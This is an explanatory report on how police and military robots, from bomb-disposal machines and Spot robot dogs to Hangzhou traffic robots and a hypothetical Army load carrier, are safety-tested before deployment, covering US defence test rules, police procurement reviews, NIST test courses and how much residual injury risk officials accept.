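# Safety testing of police and military robots before deployment, and how much physical risk to people is acceptable

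## Which robots do police and armed forces use around people, and what does testing them mean?

Police and armed forces use robots to look or reach into places where they would rather not send a person, such as a room with a suspected bomb, a tunnel, or a flat where a man with a knife has locked the door. In some cities, robots now also stand at ordinary road junctions. The newer machines are technically called embodied AI systems, meaning machines with bodies that sense and act on their surroundings with some help from AI software. This report calls them robots.

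Safety testing before deployment means finding out how a police or military robot could injure someone, how likely that is, and which changes make it less likely. Testing never eliminates the risk of injury, so an official has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

It matters whether a person or the robot itself controls each movement. A robot is teleoperated when a person drives it from a distance and chooses each movement. An autonomous function is a task the robot carries out without a person choosing each step, such as walking to a point or following someone. Most current robots combine teleoperation with autonomous functions.

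### The main kinds of robot

Bomb-disposal robots are the oldest kind. Police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and their use spread in the early 2000s, the roboticist Robin Murphy told Bloomberg News in an article reposted by HuffPost Greece. Some of the technology reached American police through a federal programme that passes on military equipment, according to *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications* from the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center (CJTTEC), which briefs US police on equipment. The early models ran on wheels or tracks, and officers used them for bomb work and reconnaissance. Police now send similar machines, called tactical robots, into armed standoffs and hostage incidents.

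The New York City Police Department (NYPD) policy *Remote Controlled Robots*, dated 4 February 2026, describes the department's two tracked models. The PackBot 525 weighs about 26 kilograms, moves at up to 9 kilometres an hour and can lift 20 kilograms with its arm. The Avatar weighs 11 kilograms and is small enough for tight indoor spaces. Operators control both robots remotely and can talk through them with people nearby.

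The NYPD's third tactical robot, Digidog, is a newer type of robot that walks on four legs and weighs about 32 kilograms. Boston Dynamics makes it and sells it as Spot. Its legs let it climb stairs and cross rubble that stop many tracked machines. The operator steers with a tablet and joystick and directs the arm, but software controls the legs because nobody could place four feet by hand on a staircase. CJTTEC explains that sensors track the robot's position and the ground around it, and control algorithms adjust the gait and the path of each leg in real time to keep it upright. A robot dog can also get up after a fall, and some models open doors with little input from the operator.

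The NYPD describes its robots as manually operated, but this is only partly true, because the operator controls the route and the arm while software balances the legs. The same applies in Seattle, where *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that police said their Spot does not use AI to make independent decisions. If the robot turns into the wrong bedroom, the operator has made a mistake, but if it slips on the stairs, the balancing software may be at fault. A test plan that covers only the operator's control or only the software would miss one of these sources of failure.

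More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed and high-risk incidents) in the United States and Canada use the robot dog Spot, according to its maker, cited in a Bloomberg article carried by HuffPost Greece. Seattle's city council approved the purchase of one in April 2026 after a privacy and security review, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026), and technicians there can drive it from up to a mile away. Police in Portland, Oregon, bought theirs in November 2024 for about $150,000. They plan to use it for suspicious items and armed suspects but not for patrol, according to 1190 KEX's *Robot Dog Joins Metro Explosives Disposal Unit* (2025).

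US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a newer customer, planned to spend up to $2 million on Spots for inspection and "hazard assessment", according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). Contract records described in Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (2026) show a $1.3 million order for four robots with accessories.

The riot and crowd-control unit of the police in Łódź, Poland, has received a four-legged robot under an EU-funded project on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. An operator steers it with a controller, and it can play voice messages and relay orders to people in a room, according to RMF24's *Czworonożna platforma krocząca, czyli policyjny robot wkracza do akcji*. The Greek news site Enikos.gr reports that Edyta Machnik, a Łódź police officer, said the robot can enter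 a room first and send back images of any threat.

In patrol robots, by contrast, software controls most of the movement and people supervise. The most visible examples are in China. Since May 2026, SUPCON has placed 15 traffic robots in Hangzhou. Each is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms, and has wheels and jointed arms for police hand signals. The company told Reuters that they move between preset positions at junctions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control (*China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, Reuters report in The Standard, 2026). They have no power of arrest. According to Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026), they warn riders without helmets and use a large language model to answer questions from the public.

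Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, have begun to take on similar duties. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, reported for the state-run Global Times that a 1.78-metre humanoid patrolled preset routes around a stadium during a race with 36,000 runners. Its maker, DEEP Robotics, provided the account of what it can do. In the United States, police humanoids are still mostly a proposal. Singh, a police lieutenant, suggests in the essay *Humanoids in uniform* using them for lobby reports, translation and traffic duty, but concedes that nobody has settled whether the department, the supervising officer or the manufacturer would be responsible for an injury.

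Armed military robots are typically wheeled or tracked vehicles with a gun or missile launcher on top. A soldier usually drives the vehicle and fires the weapon from a distance, while software may follow a route, steady the gun or mark possible targets on a screen. Armed forces also buy unarmed robots. For example, Scripps News reports that the firm that holds ICE's contract sold at least one robot dog to the US Air Force in 2022. Police robots are normally unarmed, although Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 with an explosive on a wheeled robot.

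### A robot at the door

One case is enough to explain the few terms safety engineers use for this. A man who may have a knife has barricaded himself in a third-floor flat. A neighbour is at home behind a thin wall, and four officers are waiting on the stairs. The police send up a four-legged robot with an arm to open the door and a loudspeaker to talk to him. Its operator is on the floor below, watching the video feed.

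Police have faced worse situations than this invented one. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. State police sent in a Spot robot to corner him and then used tear gas, according to HuffPost Greece. The robot's operator recalled that the suspect was "stunned".

A hazard is a condition that could lead to injury. The NYPD lists several that apply to the flat. Its robots may fall because of stairs, slopes, slippery surfaces, cords, bright obstacles or a lost signal, and their joints have pinch points that can catch fingers even when the power is off. A mishap is an unplanned event that injures or kills someone or damages property. The wet top step is a hazard, and a mishap occurs if the robot slides off it onto an officer's leg. Sliding down an empty flight of stairs and breaking its camera would also be a mishap, but a much less severe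 one.

Risk combines how severe a mishap would be with how probable it is. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the robot falls once in 200 climbs and an officer is standing below it in one climb out of ten. If the two are independent, the robot falls towards an officer once in 2,000 climbs (1/200 × 1/10). If the police then ban standing on the stairs while the robot climbs, and officers obey the rule nine times out of ten, the figure drops to one in 20,000.

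That remainder, plus what is left of every other hazard in the flat, is the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all chosen safety measures are in place. Risk acceptance is a named official's recorded decision to expose people to it. The official should ask where the one in 20,000 figure came from. Officers may crowd the stairs on the same nights that everyone is in a hurry and the steps are wet, in which case the two events are not independent and the true risk is higher.

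Verification means checking that the robot meets its specification. If the specification requires the robot to stop within a second of losing its radio link, testers cut the link many times and time the stop. Validation means checking that the specification suits the real use. A robot can pass every verification test and still be wrong for the job. Stopping is sensible on a factory floor, but in the flat, a robot that stops in the only doorway blocks the man's way out and the officers' way in. If the stop also cuts power to the motors, a legged robot will collapse, perhaps on the stairs.

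Testers need a clear account of the intended use to validate a robot, and buyers do not always give one. ICE mentions tunnels in its records, but also an arm that can look on top of closets and bunk beds, which suggests rooms where people live. Boston Dynamics told Scripps News that it is false to suggest the robots will support detentions or deportations. ICE has not disclosed where it will deploy them or how it will train its agents. A tester could already check the four robots against their data sheet, but could not validate them until someone decides which people they will be used around.

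Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix faults. They run the robot up a practice staircase, wet the steps, move it from carpet to tile, and cut the signal. They record what failed, change the software, and test again. CJTTEC gives a reasonable list of conditions to try: slick floors, changes of surface, weak connections, and obstacles that leave a robot "confused".

In operational testing, typical users operate the robot in realistic conditions. For the barricade, ordinary members of the tactical team, rather than the maker's best driver, would operate it in a furnished flat at night, with radios busy and someone playing the man inside. This reveals problems that tests on an engineer's staircase will not, such as an operator losing track of which way the robot is facing or an officer walking up behind it out of habit.

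What a test measures matters as much as where it takes place. SUPCON told Reuters that it had run its traffic robots for thousands of hours in school zones, rush-hour traffic and bad weather, and that they recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. The Standard printed the claim but noted that Reuters could not verify the company's results in Hangzhou. Even if the accuracy figure is right, it doesn't measure how often a 98-kilogram robot bumps into pedestrians. Useful measures of physical safety would be contacts, near misses and emergency stops per hour of running.

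### Who can get hurt, and why factory evidence falls short

A robot can hurt three groups of people: operators, bystanders and subjects. Operators are the people who use it, including, in the barricade, the officers working alongside the driver. Bystanders are people who happen to be nearby, such as the neighbour. Subjects are the people the robot is sent to find, question or restrain, here the man himself. The groups differ in what they know and what they can refuse. An officer can have training and a briefing, and can step back, while the neighbour may not know there is a robot in the building.

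People can move from one group to another. A cyclist at a Hangzhou junction is a bystander until the robot flags him for riding without a helmet, which makes him closer to a subject. A hostage is a bystander even if the police sent the robot in to help her.

According to HuffPost Greece, most of Boston Dynamics' customers are industrial, so a police buyer may reasonably ask whether safety evidence from factories is enough. In industry, that evidence often takes the form of a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by test results, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Some of the evidence also applies to police use, because how often a motor fails, how hot the battery gets and how quickly the stop button works are much the same in a flat as in a factory.

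Factory safety cases rest on assumptions about people that do not hold for police robots. They assume workers who are trained, took the job knowing the robot was there, and have every reason to keep clear of it. The instructions that come with police robots rely on similar assumptions. The NYPD passes on its manufacturers' advice to keep a safe clearance, give the robot the right of way, not approach it while it is moving, and leave touching it or switching it off to trained operators. This is sound advice for officers, but a man in a flat that police send a robot into has never read it, and he may be drunk, terrified or determined to break the machine. He can throw a blanket over the cameras, grab the arm or kick the robot down the stairs towards the people below.

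Boston Dynamics' terms of sale rule out "unstructured use" of its products in the home, according to CJTTEC, and the NYPD bars its tactical robots from "routine home environments". A police siege is not routine, and the department expressly allows the robots for incidents involving barricaded suspects. But a home under siege has the same loose rugs, cables and narrow hallways as any other, and a child may be asleep in the next room.

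Police robots also differ from factory robots in how close they have to get to people. Factories protect people largely by keeping them away from robots, using fences, floor markings or sensors that slow the machine when someone comes near. A robot that police send to find a man has to go towards him, and in Hyannis its purpose was to corner the suspect. A test that shows only that the robot avoids people who keep away from it leaves out the part of the job most likely to injure someone. Testers can partly simulate that contact with padded dummies and with role players who shout, grab and kick. But role players have agreed to take part and know that any knife is rubber, so even a good rehearsal is a weak guide to what a frightened man will do.

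## How are military robots tested before they are fielded?

The US Department of Defense tests robots in stages. Engineers start with analysis on paper, then run simulations, bench tests and trials on a closed range before giving the robot to soldiers. People get closer to the robot at each stage, so testers want to find dangerous faults early, when they can fix them in software before anyone is hurt.

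Suppose the Army wants an unarmed six-wheeled robot to follow soldiers on foot, carrying their water and ammunition. It weighs 900 kilograms when loaded. Developers have trained its software on labelled pictures to recognise people, and it should stop when someone is in its path. One soldier has a tablet with a stop button but does not steer. The robot could still run over a soldier who trips in front of it or pin a farmer against a wall.

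### Orders and advice

Programme managers, the officials who run the purchase, work under both binding rules and non-binding guidance. Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.89 requires the armed services to carry out both developmental and operational tests. DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), adds binding procedures for operational tests of systems that use AI or act autonomously. DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is also binding but covers only weapons.

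The Department of Defense published two guidebooks in 2025 with advice on testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* deals mainly with software that learns from data. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* deals with whole machines that act without continuous human control. This second guidebook includes a note that it "is not a directive", so managers are not required to follow it.

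Most of the detail on the early stages is in the guidebooks, while the binding manual covers operational testing, which comes near the end. A programme could probably skip much of the work that finds faults cheaply and still comply, as long as it met the general rules on testing and system safety.

### Finding hazards on paper

Hazard analysis can begin before there is a machine to test. Under Instruction 5000.89, developmental testing starts while officials are still writing the requirements, so that testers can check that each one is measurable. According to the autonomy guidebook, testers have often had little part in this. A requirement that the carrier "follow soldiers safely" is too vague to measure. A measurable requirement would be that it stop at least two metres short of a person who is standing, kneeling or lying down, from any speed up to two metres a second.

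The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) repeated a long-standing instruction that programme managers prevent hazards where they can and manage the ones they cannot avoid. With autonomous robots, it is no longer enough to ask what happens when a part breaks. The carrier could crush someone with every part in working order if its designers never considered that a soldier might be asleep in the grass.

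In the autonomy guidebook, the department recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first write down the losses they want to prevent, such as a crushed foot, and the hazardous states that lead to them, such as the carrier moving while a person is within reach. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, including the soldier's tablet, the software, and the motors and brakes, and what information each part sends back.

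Next, the analysts examine how each command in the diagram could do harm. A command to brake is dangerous if it never comes, comes too late or ends too soon. It can also be dangerous at the wrong moment, for instance if the carrier stops suddenly on a steep, muddy track and slides back into the soldier behind it. Finally, the analysts look for causes. For example, mud might cover a camera, and the software might classify the dark image as an empty road.

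In a 2023 case study, which the autonomy guidebook summarises, Bowers and Thomas described how a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The team did this after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the first flight test. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Several concerned the moment when a human takes over from the software. The handover procedure was ambiguous in places, and the manoeuvre meant to make it safe might have been dangerous.

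The case is good evidence that the mandatory checks had missed issues, though it cannot show how many accidents the changes prevented. Another team might have found 20 issues or 80, since the results depend heavily on who does the analysis. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so engineers still have to estimate how likely each mishap is before they can place it in the risk matrix used to determine which official may accept the risk.

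### Simulation and held-back data

Testers cannot drive the carrier through every situation it might meet. With ordinary machinery, they can often test a few conditions and assume that the results hold in between. According to the AI guidebook, this fails for many AI components because a small change in the input can alter the output, the model's inner workings are hard to read, and its behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data. For example, a carrier that stops for a soldier in green might not stop for the same soldier in a white snow suit. Developers also change these systems quickly, so last month's test results may not apply to the current software.

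According to the autonomy guidebook, simulations that run faster than real time can test the software in trillions of scenarios. They do this by simplifying the world, which makes them less accurate. In simulations of the carrier, for example, farmers move only as a programmer expected them to.

The guidebook recommends alternating between large, crude experiments and small, accurate ones. The first batch of simulations might show that the carrier always stops for people standing in daylight and always fails in thick smoke. The testers would learn little from repeating either case. They should look for the conditions in which the carrier starts to fail, perhaps with a person crouching 15 metres away at dusk, and test the real carrier there. If it hits a dummy that it avoided in simulation, the testers have to correct the simulation and rerun the earlier batch.

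Although the developer usually has the most detailed model of its own machine, the Department of Defense (DoD) advises using government-owned simulations to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. Under DoD Instruction 5000.61, which is binding, officials may base decisions on a simulation only after checking it and accrediting it for a specific use. For example, a simulation accredited for driving on desert tracks should not count as evidence about driving on a village street.

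The learned part of the software needs its own test, and Manual 5000.101 sets strict rules for the data. Developers train the model on one set of examples, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers to measure the finished model. The operational testers keep another set to themselves, which must share no examples with the others and must include conditions unlike those in the training data. This set is needed because a model can score well on familiar pictures without having learned to recognise people in general.

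One of the scores is recall, the share of real people that the software finds. As an invented example, suppose the hidden set has 10,000 pictures with a person in them and the software finds the person in 9,900, a recall of 99%. If only 200 of the pictures show someone lying down and all 100 misses are among them, recall for people lying down is 50%, and these are the people least able to get out of the way. The overall figure can hide the failure that the hazard analysis predicted, so testers should report recall separately for each hazardous situation.

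Precision is the share of the software's "person" reports that are correct, so false alarms lower it. If the carrier keeps stopping for bushes, soldiers may start to override it, and its good recall would then no longer protect people.

### On the bench

Testers then move from testing software alone to testing it with hardware. The autonomy guidebook advises starting small, for example with one camera and the detector it feeds, then adding the other sensors, and only later testing the complete vehicle. This makes faults easier to trace. The complete vehicle can still fail even if each part works on its own, because some behaviour appears only when the parts interact.

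One bench test runs the software on the carrier's own computer in a real-time simulation to check whether it decides quickly enough. On a developer's powerful workstation, the software might take 0.2 seconds to recognise a person and order a stop. At two metres a second, the carrier travels 40 centimetres in that time. If the smaller computer on board takes 0.7 seconds, the carrier travels 1.4 metres before it starts to brake. The slower computer alone could make the carrier fail a requirement to stop two metres short of a person, even if the software makes every decision correctly.

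The team also causes failures on purpose, which the guidebook calls failure path testing. They feed the software random or impossible inputs, disconnect a sensor, slow the network or crash a program, and check whether the machine fails in a predictable and safe way. For the carrier, they would test whether it brakes when a camera fails or keeps driving using the last good image.

Before risking the real vehicle, testers can install the software on a substitute they already understand well. Aircraft testers may start with a cheap remote-controlled model and work up to a converted fighter. An electric utility cart could be the substitute for the carrier. But testers can learn little from a light cart about how 900 kilograms will slide on wet clay, so they need to measure the stopping distances again on the carrier itself.

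### On a closed range

The complete carrier now drives on a closed track. The test team places standing, kneeling and lying dummies in its path and swings others out from behind a wall. The team measures how far from each dummy the carrier stops, how often it hits one, how often it stops when nothing is in its way, and what it does when the soldier's tablet loses its signal.

Government testers usually run this stage or watch it closely. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) combines developmental tests, independent operational tests and evaluations for the officials who decide on purchases, according to its *Army TEC Update 2019* (2023). ATEC also has procedures for testing unmanned ground vehicles. The U.S. Army Developmental Test Command, whose headquarters has since become part of ATEC, published one on safety and performance, TOP 2-2-540. Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland prepared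 another, the command's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems*.

Testers are at some risk because they often have to run an autonomous system before anyone fully understands its hazards. The autonomy guidebook recommends emergency stop buttons and a runtime monitor, which is a separate program that can take over and bring the machine to a safe state. Testers can also mix real and simulated objects. For example, a real load-carrying robot can drive across an empty field while its software receives images of a crowd, so a mistake injures nobody. The images cannot reproduce how people push, stumble or reach for the load, so testers have to use dummies to reproduce some of these movements.

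Unexplained contact with a dummy should stop the trials until the team finds the cause. The department criticises waiting for a safety failure and then fixing it, which it calls "fly-fix-fly", and is wary of adding safety monitors late. Both are tempting when a programme is behind schedule, because the hardware already exists and another day of testing looks like progress.

### The safety release

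Up to this point, the people near the carrier have been engineers and professional testers. According to *Safety Verification*, a summary of Army rules archived in 2013, the Army requires a safety release "before any hands-on training, use, or maintenance by troops". This formal document indicates that the system is safe for typical troops to use and maintain. If the unit keeps the equipment after the trial, a safety confirmation replaces the release.

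The safety release is the clearest stopping point in the process. Without it, soldiers may not touch the carrier, so an operational test with them cannot start, whereas a poor simulation result leads to an argument about what to fix. ATEC issues the release, rather than the manufacturer or the office buying the machine, both of which may be under pressure to keep to a schedule.

The U.S. Army revised the regulation behind these rules, *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program*, in July 2023, and ATEC still uses the safety release. According to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, the command is "significantly streamlining" the process to get equipment to soldiers sooner, with the Army Evaluation Center in charge. Cutting duplicate paperwork would do no harm, but the change would be dangerous if evaluators began signing releases before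 they had seen the range results, or relied on the manufacturer's data where they used to have their own.

The release also concerns only the troops who will use and maintain the carrier, so the safety of the farmer by the wall depends on whether the earlier trials included someone like him.

### Ordinary soldiers try it

The soldiers who use the carrier in the operational test are tired, have other things to watch, and have had only the normal training. Independent testers run the test, and for an Army robot those testers are ATEC and its subordinate commands.

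For example, soldiers have tested the Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II, a medium-sized robot for finding, identifying and disposing of hazards at a distance. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Fort Hood Soldiers Put Army's Latest Robot to the Test* reports that chemical, engineer and bomb-disposal soldiers tried it alongside a National Guard team, with a test officer from the Army Operational Test Command. Testing with different users is useful because the same robot can be safe in one job and a nuisance or a danger in another. A bomb technician drives it slowly towards an object that nobody wants to disturb, while an engineer may be clearing a route with other soldiers close behind.

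Manual 5000.101 gives a long list of things to evaluate. Testers record how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something nobody asked for, and how quickly it responds. They also check the instructions and whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it misbehaves, and react in time to prevent harm. With the carrier, testers could check what happens when it starts to turn towards a resting soldier. They would look at whether the soldier with the tablet notices and can find the stop button with a cold, gloved hand.

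The manual is binding, and its clause on system safety covers accidents, mistakes or misuse that could harm, for example, users, equipment or other systems. The clause does not mention bystanders, so testers decide whether to consider them. The department's autonomy guidebook lists the killing or injury of bystanders as a possible result of poor safety testing, but the guidebook is only advisory.

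A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, which the department plans to add when test procedures mature. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to make a series of choices in changing surroundings. Keeping a four-legged robot upright on rubble requires such a series of choices. Generative AI includes the large language models that let a robot hold a conversation, as the traffic robots in Hangzhou do. A military robot that used either would still have to undergo operational testing under the general rules, but its testers would lack binding procedures for the part they understand least. The AI guidebook also leaves most of this material to future editions.

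Operational testers report on whether the carrier works and is suitable for its users, but they do not decide whether the Army buys it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official responsible for this testing, must approve any exception to the manual for programmes on a special oversight list. For other programmes, more depends on the service that wants the robot.

### The decision to field it

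Whoever makes the final decision needs all of this evidence in one place. The autonomy guidebook recommends an assurance case, which is similar to the safety case used in industry. A reader should be able to trace a claim, such as that the carrier stops for people lying down, back to the pictures, the bench timings, the dummies and the soldiers' trial. A named official also has to accept the residual risk.

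Approval can be limited. Under what the guidebook calls task-based certification, testers clear a system for particular tasks and add more as evidence builds up. The Army might let the carrier follow soldiers on Army training areas by day but keep it out of villages until it has passed trials with civilians nearby. This depends on commanders respecting the limits, and they may be tempted to ignore them if the machine has been reliable for months on a base and they need it one night when the only road runs through a village.

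The department also accepts that a validated runtime monitor can reduce the evidence needed about the AI. If a simple program reliably stops the carrier whenever something solid is within two metres, it matters less whether the AI recognises that object as a person. This is reasonable, but more of the evidence must then be about the monitor, and the guidebook acknowledges that the boundary between safe and unsafe is hard to define. For example, soldiers could never load the carrier if the monitor enforced the two-metre limit at all times, but switching it off for loading would remove that protection when people are closest.

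The guidebook leaves a hard case unresolved. Commanders badly want a system for a coming operation, and using it now could save lives. But testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times. The department writes that the responsible decision may be unclear. A good record of the tests at least makes it clearer, because officials can compare the known faults with the operation's conditions and perhaps use the system only where those faults matter least.

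Testing should continue after fielding, because the worst failures are often too rare to appear in a trial. Under Manual 5000.101, programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, such as a different sensor or a change in the data the system receives. For the carrier, a move from desert to snow should be a trigger even if its software is unchanged. Testers also support ways of returning to an earlier software version if a new one causes problems.

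### When the robot carries a weapon

If the Army mounts a gun on the carrier, Directive 3000.09 applies. The January 2023 text covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, both lethal and non-lethal. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has chosen, although its software may find potential targets, track them and time the shot.

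Both versions of the armed carrier would need rigorous hardware and software checks, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests that include an enemy who adapts and tries to fool the machine. These requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon and whether or not its central test officials oversee the programme. They would also apply to a prototype in operational use, which the directive counts as fielded.

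Retesting after changes is one of the directive's most useful provisions because it addresses a common software problem, in which a repair in one place causes a fault in another. After the initial operational test, engineers must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features. If an update gives the armed carrier a new mode, such as pursuing a vehicle, the test director can order more tests of it. Changes in how the machine switches between modes may require another operational test of the whole system.

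If a robot's software selects its own targets, senior officials must normally approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. At the first review, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that adequate test plans exist. At the second, they check the test results, the training, the controls and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

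Weapons exempt from the review include purely semi-autonomous ones and certain supervised defences against objects, such as systems that protect a manned base from a sudden missile attack. A carrier whose operator chose every target would therefore need the tests but not the senior approval.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approval requirement and the section of the directive that sets out the review, but not the separate section on testing, so the directive still requires realistic tests of an urgent weapon. However, senior officials outside the programme use the review to confirm that the tests took place and were good enough, so a waiver removes one of the checks on testing.

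The directive focuses mainly on one kind of failure, the unintended engagement, which means force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including excessive collateral damage. It explicitly calls for reducing this risk to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, rather than to the lowest possible level. An armed carrier that reverses over its own operator has not carried out an unintended engagement, so that accident falls under general system safety rules, which the directive also invokes.

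The directive does not cover the carrier without its gun, because it excludes unarmed platforms, whether remotely operated or autonomous. This makes sense for a policy about human judgement over the use of force, since a supply vehicle is more like a lorry than a weapon. The unarmed carrier is still subject to the safety release, the operational test manual and the ordinary safety rules. But the two senior reviews and the directive's firm wording on retesting no longer apply, even though the 900-kilogram vehicle can kill a person just as easily as before.

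A robot that used its arm to hold a person down would be harder to classify. The directive covers non-lethal force only when a weapon system applies it, and it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. In its autonomy guidebook, the department advises applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems, armed or not. This advice is sensible for any robot that works within reach of people, but programme managers do not have to follow it.

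The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has a wider scope. It covers military AI and autonomy in general, so it would include an unarmed carrier. States that endorse it agree that such systems should be rigorously tested throughout their life cycles and that people should be able to switch them off when they behave in unintended ways. According to the guidebook, 58 countries have endorsed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, while Russia, China and India have not. The declaration sets shared expectations but lets each country choose its own test standards, such as how many dummies a robot must avoid before it is fielded.

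## What do police agencies check before they use a robot?

American police forces often need local politicians to vote before they can buy a robot, and some must also explain what its cameras will record. Neither step shows whether the robot will hurt someone. A privacy and security review like Seattle's can establish who sees the video and whether outsiders could intercept it, but it can't show how often the robot falls when officers use it on stairs.

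Physical safety tests check how a robot might injure people. Before sending a robot into the barricaded flat described earlier, a police force would want results from tests on similar stairs with its own operators, and a measurement of what the arm does to a trapped hand. A robot that has the council's approval and has passed a privacy review can still crush someone's fingers. Residents may also reject a well-tested robot because they don't want the police to have it.

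### Rules in New York and Los Angeles

The NYPD's February 2026 policy on tactical robots comes from a city surveillance law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act. The department previously covered these robots in a policy on "situational awareness cameras", and wrote a separate one after the city amended the law in 2025.

Much of the document is therefore about data and permitted uses. The department does not keep video or sound from the robots and does not use facial recognition with them. It bans their use for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control and immobilising suspects. A supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether an incident calls for a robot. Some of these limits also reduce injuries. The ban on routine patrol prevents accidents such as a patrolling robot rolling over a pedestrian's foot, and the ban on immobilising suspects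 rules out one of the most dangerous kinds of contact.

The policy also has a health and safety section, which contains the list of fall and pinch hazards described earlier and a warning that misuse could cause severe injury or death. The section offers little evidence that the robot is safe. The department writes that there are "no known studies" indicating harm to health when staff follow the manufacturer's specifications and its own procedures, but that doesn't mean anyone has tested for harm. It also says that sudden falls are rare and that a falling robot stays mostly in place, but doesn't give the number of climbs or falls. The robot may stay in place on a level floor, but at 32 kilograms, it will probably fall down the stairs if it loses its footing at the top of a staircase.

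The NYPD requires regular checks of the robots' functions and batteries, which would catch a dead camera but not show how hard the arm can squeeze. The department also carries out integrity reviews and background checks on its suppliers, but these assess the companies rather than the robots. The policy contains no test results, though the department may have some that it has not published.

The department could easily improve its deployment log. Officers record the date, time, place and purpose of each deployment, the operator, and who authorised it. If they also recorded climbs, falls and contacts with people, the department could calculate its own fall rate after a year or two of ordinary work.

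California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481) treats robots as military equipment rather than as cameras. According to CJTTEC, the law requires police agencies to list such equipment and write policies for it before they use it, and they may need approval before buying it. They must also have a way to receive complaints and report each year on complaints and internal audits. CJTTEC does not describe any requirement to physically test the equipment.

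The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) went through this process to get its Spot. It gave the city council a document covering the robots it already had, past incidents in which a robot dog would have helped, what Spot can do, the total cost, and the rules for deploying it. The council approved the purchase on condition that the police report every quarter on where and why they used the robot and what happened. Those reports could be useful safety evidence if they record events such as a fall that hurt nobody, as well as how each siege ended.

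CJTTEC's checklist for buyers has a similar gap, with no item on how often the robot falls or what happens when it hits someone. It does cover the robot's purpose, community concerns, privacy, training, budget, data storage and how the agency will make sure the robot works before each deployment. Elsewhere in the brief, CJTTEC recommends "robust testing" for reliability.

### What the standard test courses measure

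Standard physical tests exist for these robots. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has led work with the standards body ASTM International on more than 50 test methods for remotely operated ground, air and water robots. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, military and civilian buyers have used the ground tests to set requirements for more than $60 million worth of robots.

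NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) describes tests that each have an apparatus that is cheap to build anywhere, a script for the operator to follow, and a numerical score. In a mobility test, robots drive a figure-of-eight path at least 150 metres long over increasingly difficult terrain, and testers compare their average speeds. In a dexterity test, the operator holds a peg in the robot's gripper and touches or inserts it into oversized holes placed around the arm's reach. Police buyers can use the scores to compare robots tested in different cities instead of relying on the makers' videos.

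Testers also record faults, which are failures that prevent the robot from completing ten or more repetitions in a row, such as a stuck vehicle or a software problem in the operator's controls. They may therefore record no fault when a robot dog slips, gets up and finishes the course, even though the slip could have broken the ankle of someone standing beside it.

The usual target is 80% reliability with 80% confidence, which testers try to show in 10, 20 or 30 runs, depending on how many fail. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would complete ten runs without a failure about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), so after ten straight successes testers can be about 89% confident that the robot is at least 80% reliable. With one failure in ten runs, their confidence drops to about 62%, which is below the target, so they need more runs. One failure in 20 runs would raise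 it to about 93%.

This standard is sensible for deciding whether a robot can do a job, because a bomb technician whose robot fails to open a door can often try again. It is far too weak for judging the risk of injury. The invented robot from the first section, which falls once in 200 climbs, would complete ten climbs without a fall about 95% of the time. To be 80% confident that a robot falls no more than once in 200 climbs, testers would need about 320 climbs in a row without a fall. NIST lets test sponsors set stricter thresholds, but meeting them takes many more days of testing.

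The test course is also easier than a real siege. NIST writes that its tests "are not intended to surprise anybody", and it encourages operators to practise them. For a full assessment, the developer supplies an expert operator so that the robot performs as well as possible. This makes comparisons fair, but the tests don't include a person trying to stop the robot, for example by throwing a blanket over its cameras.

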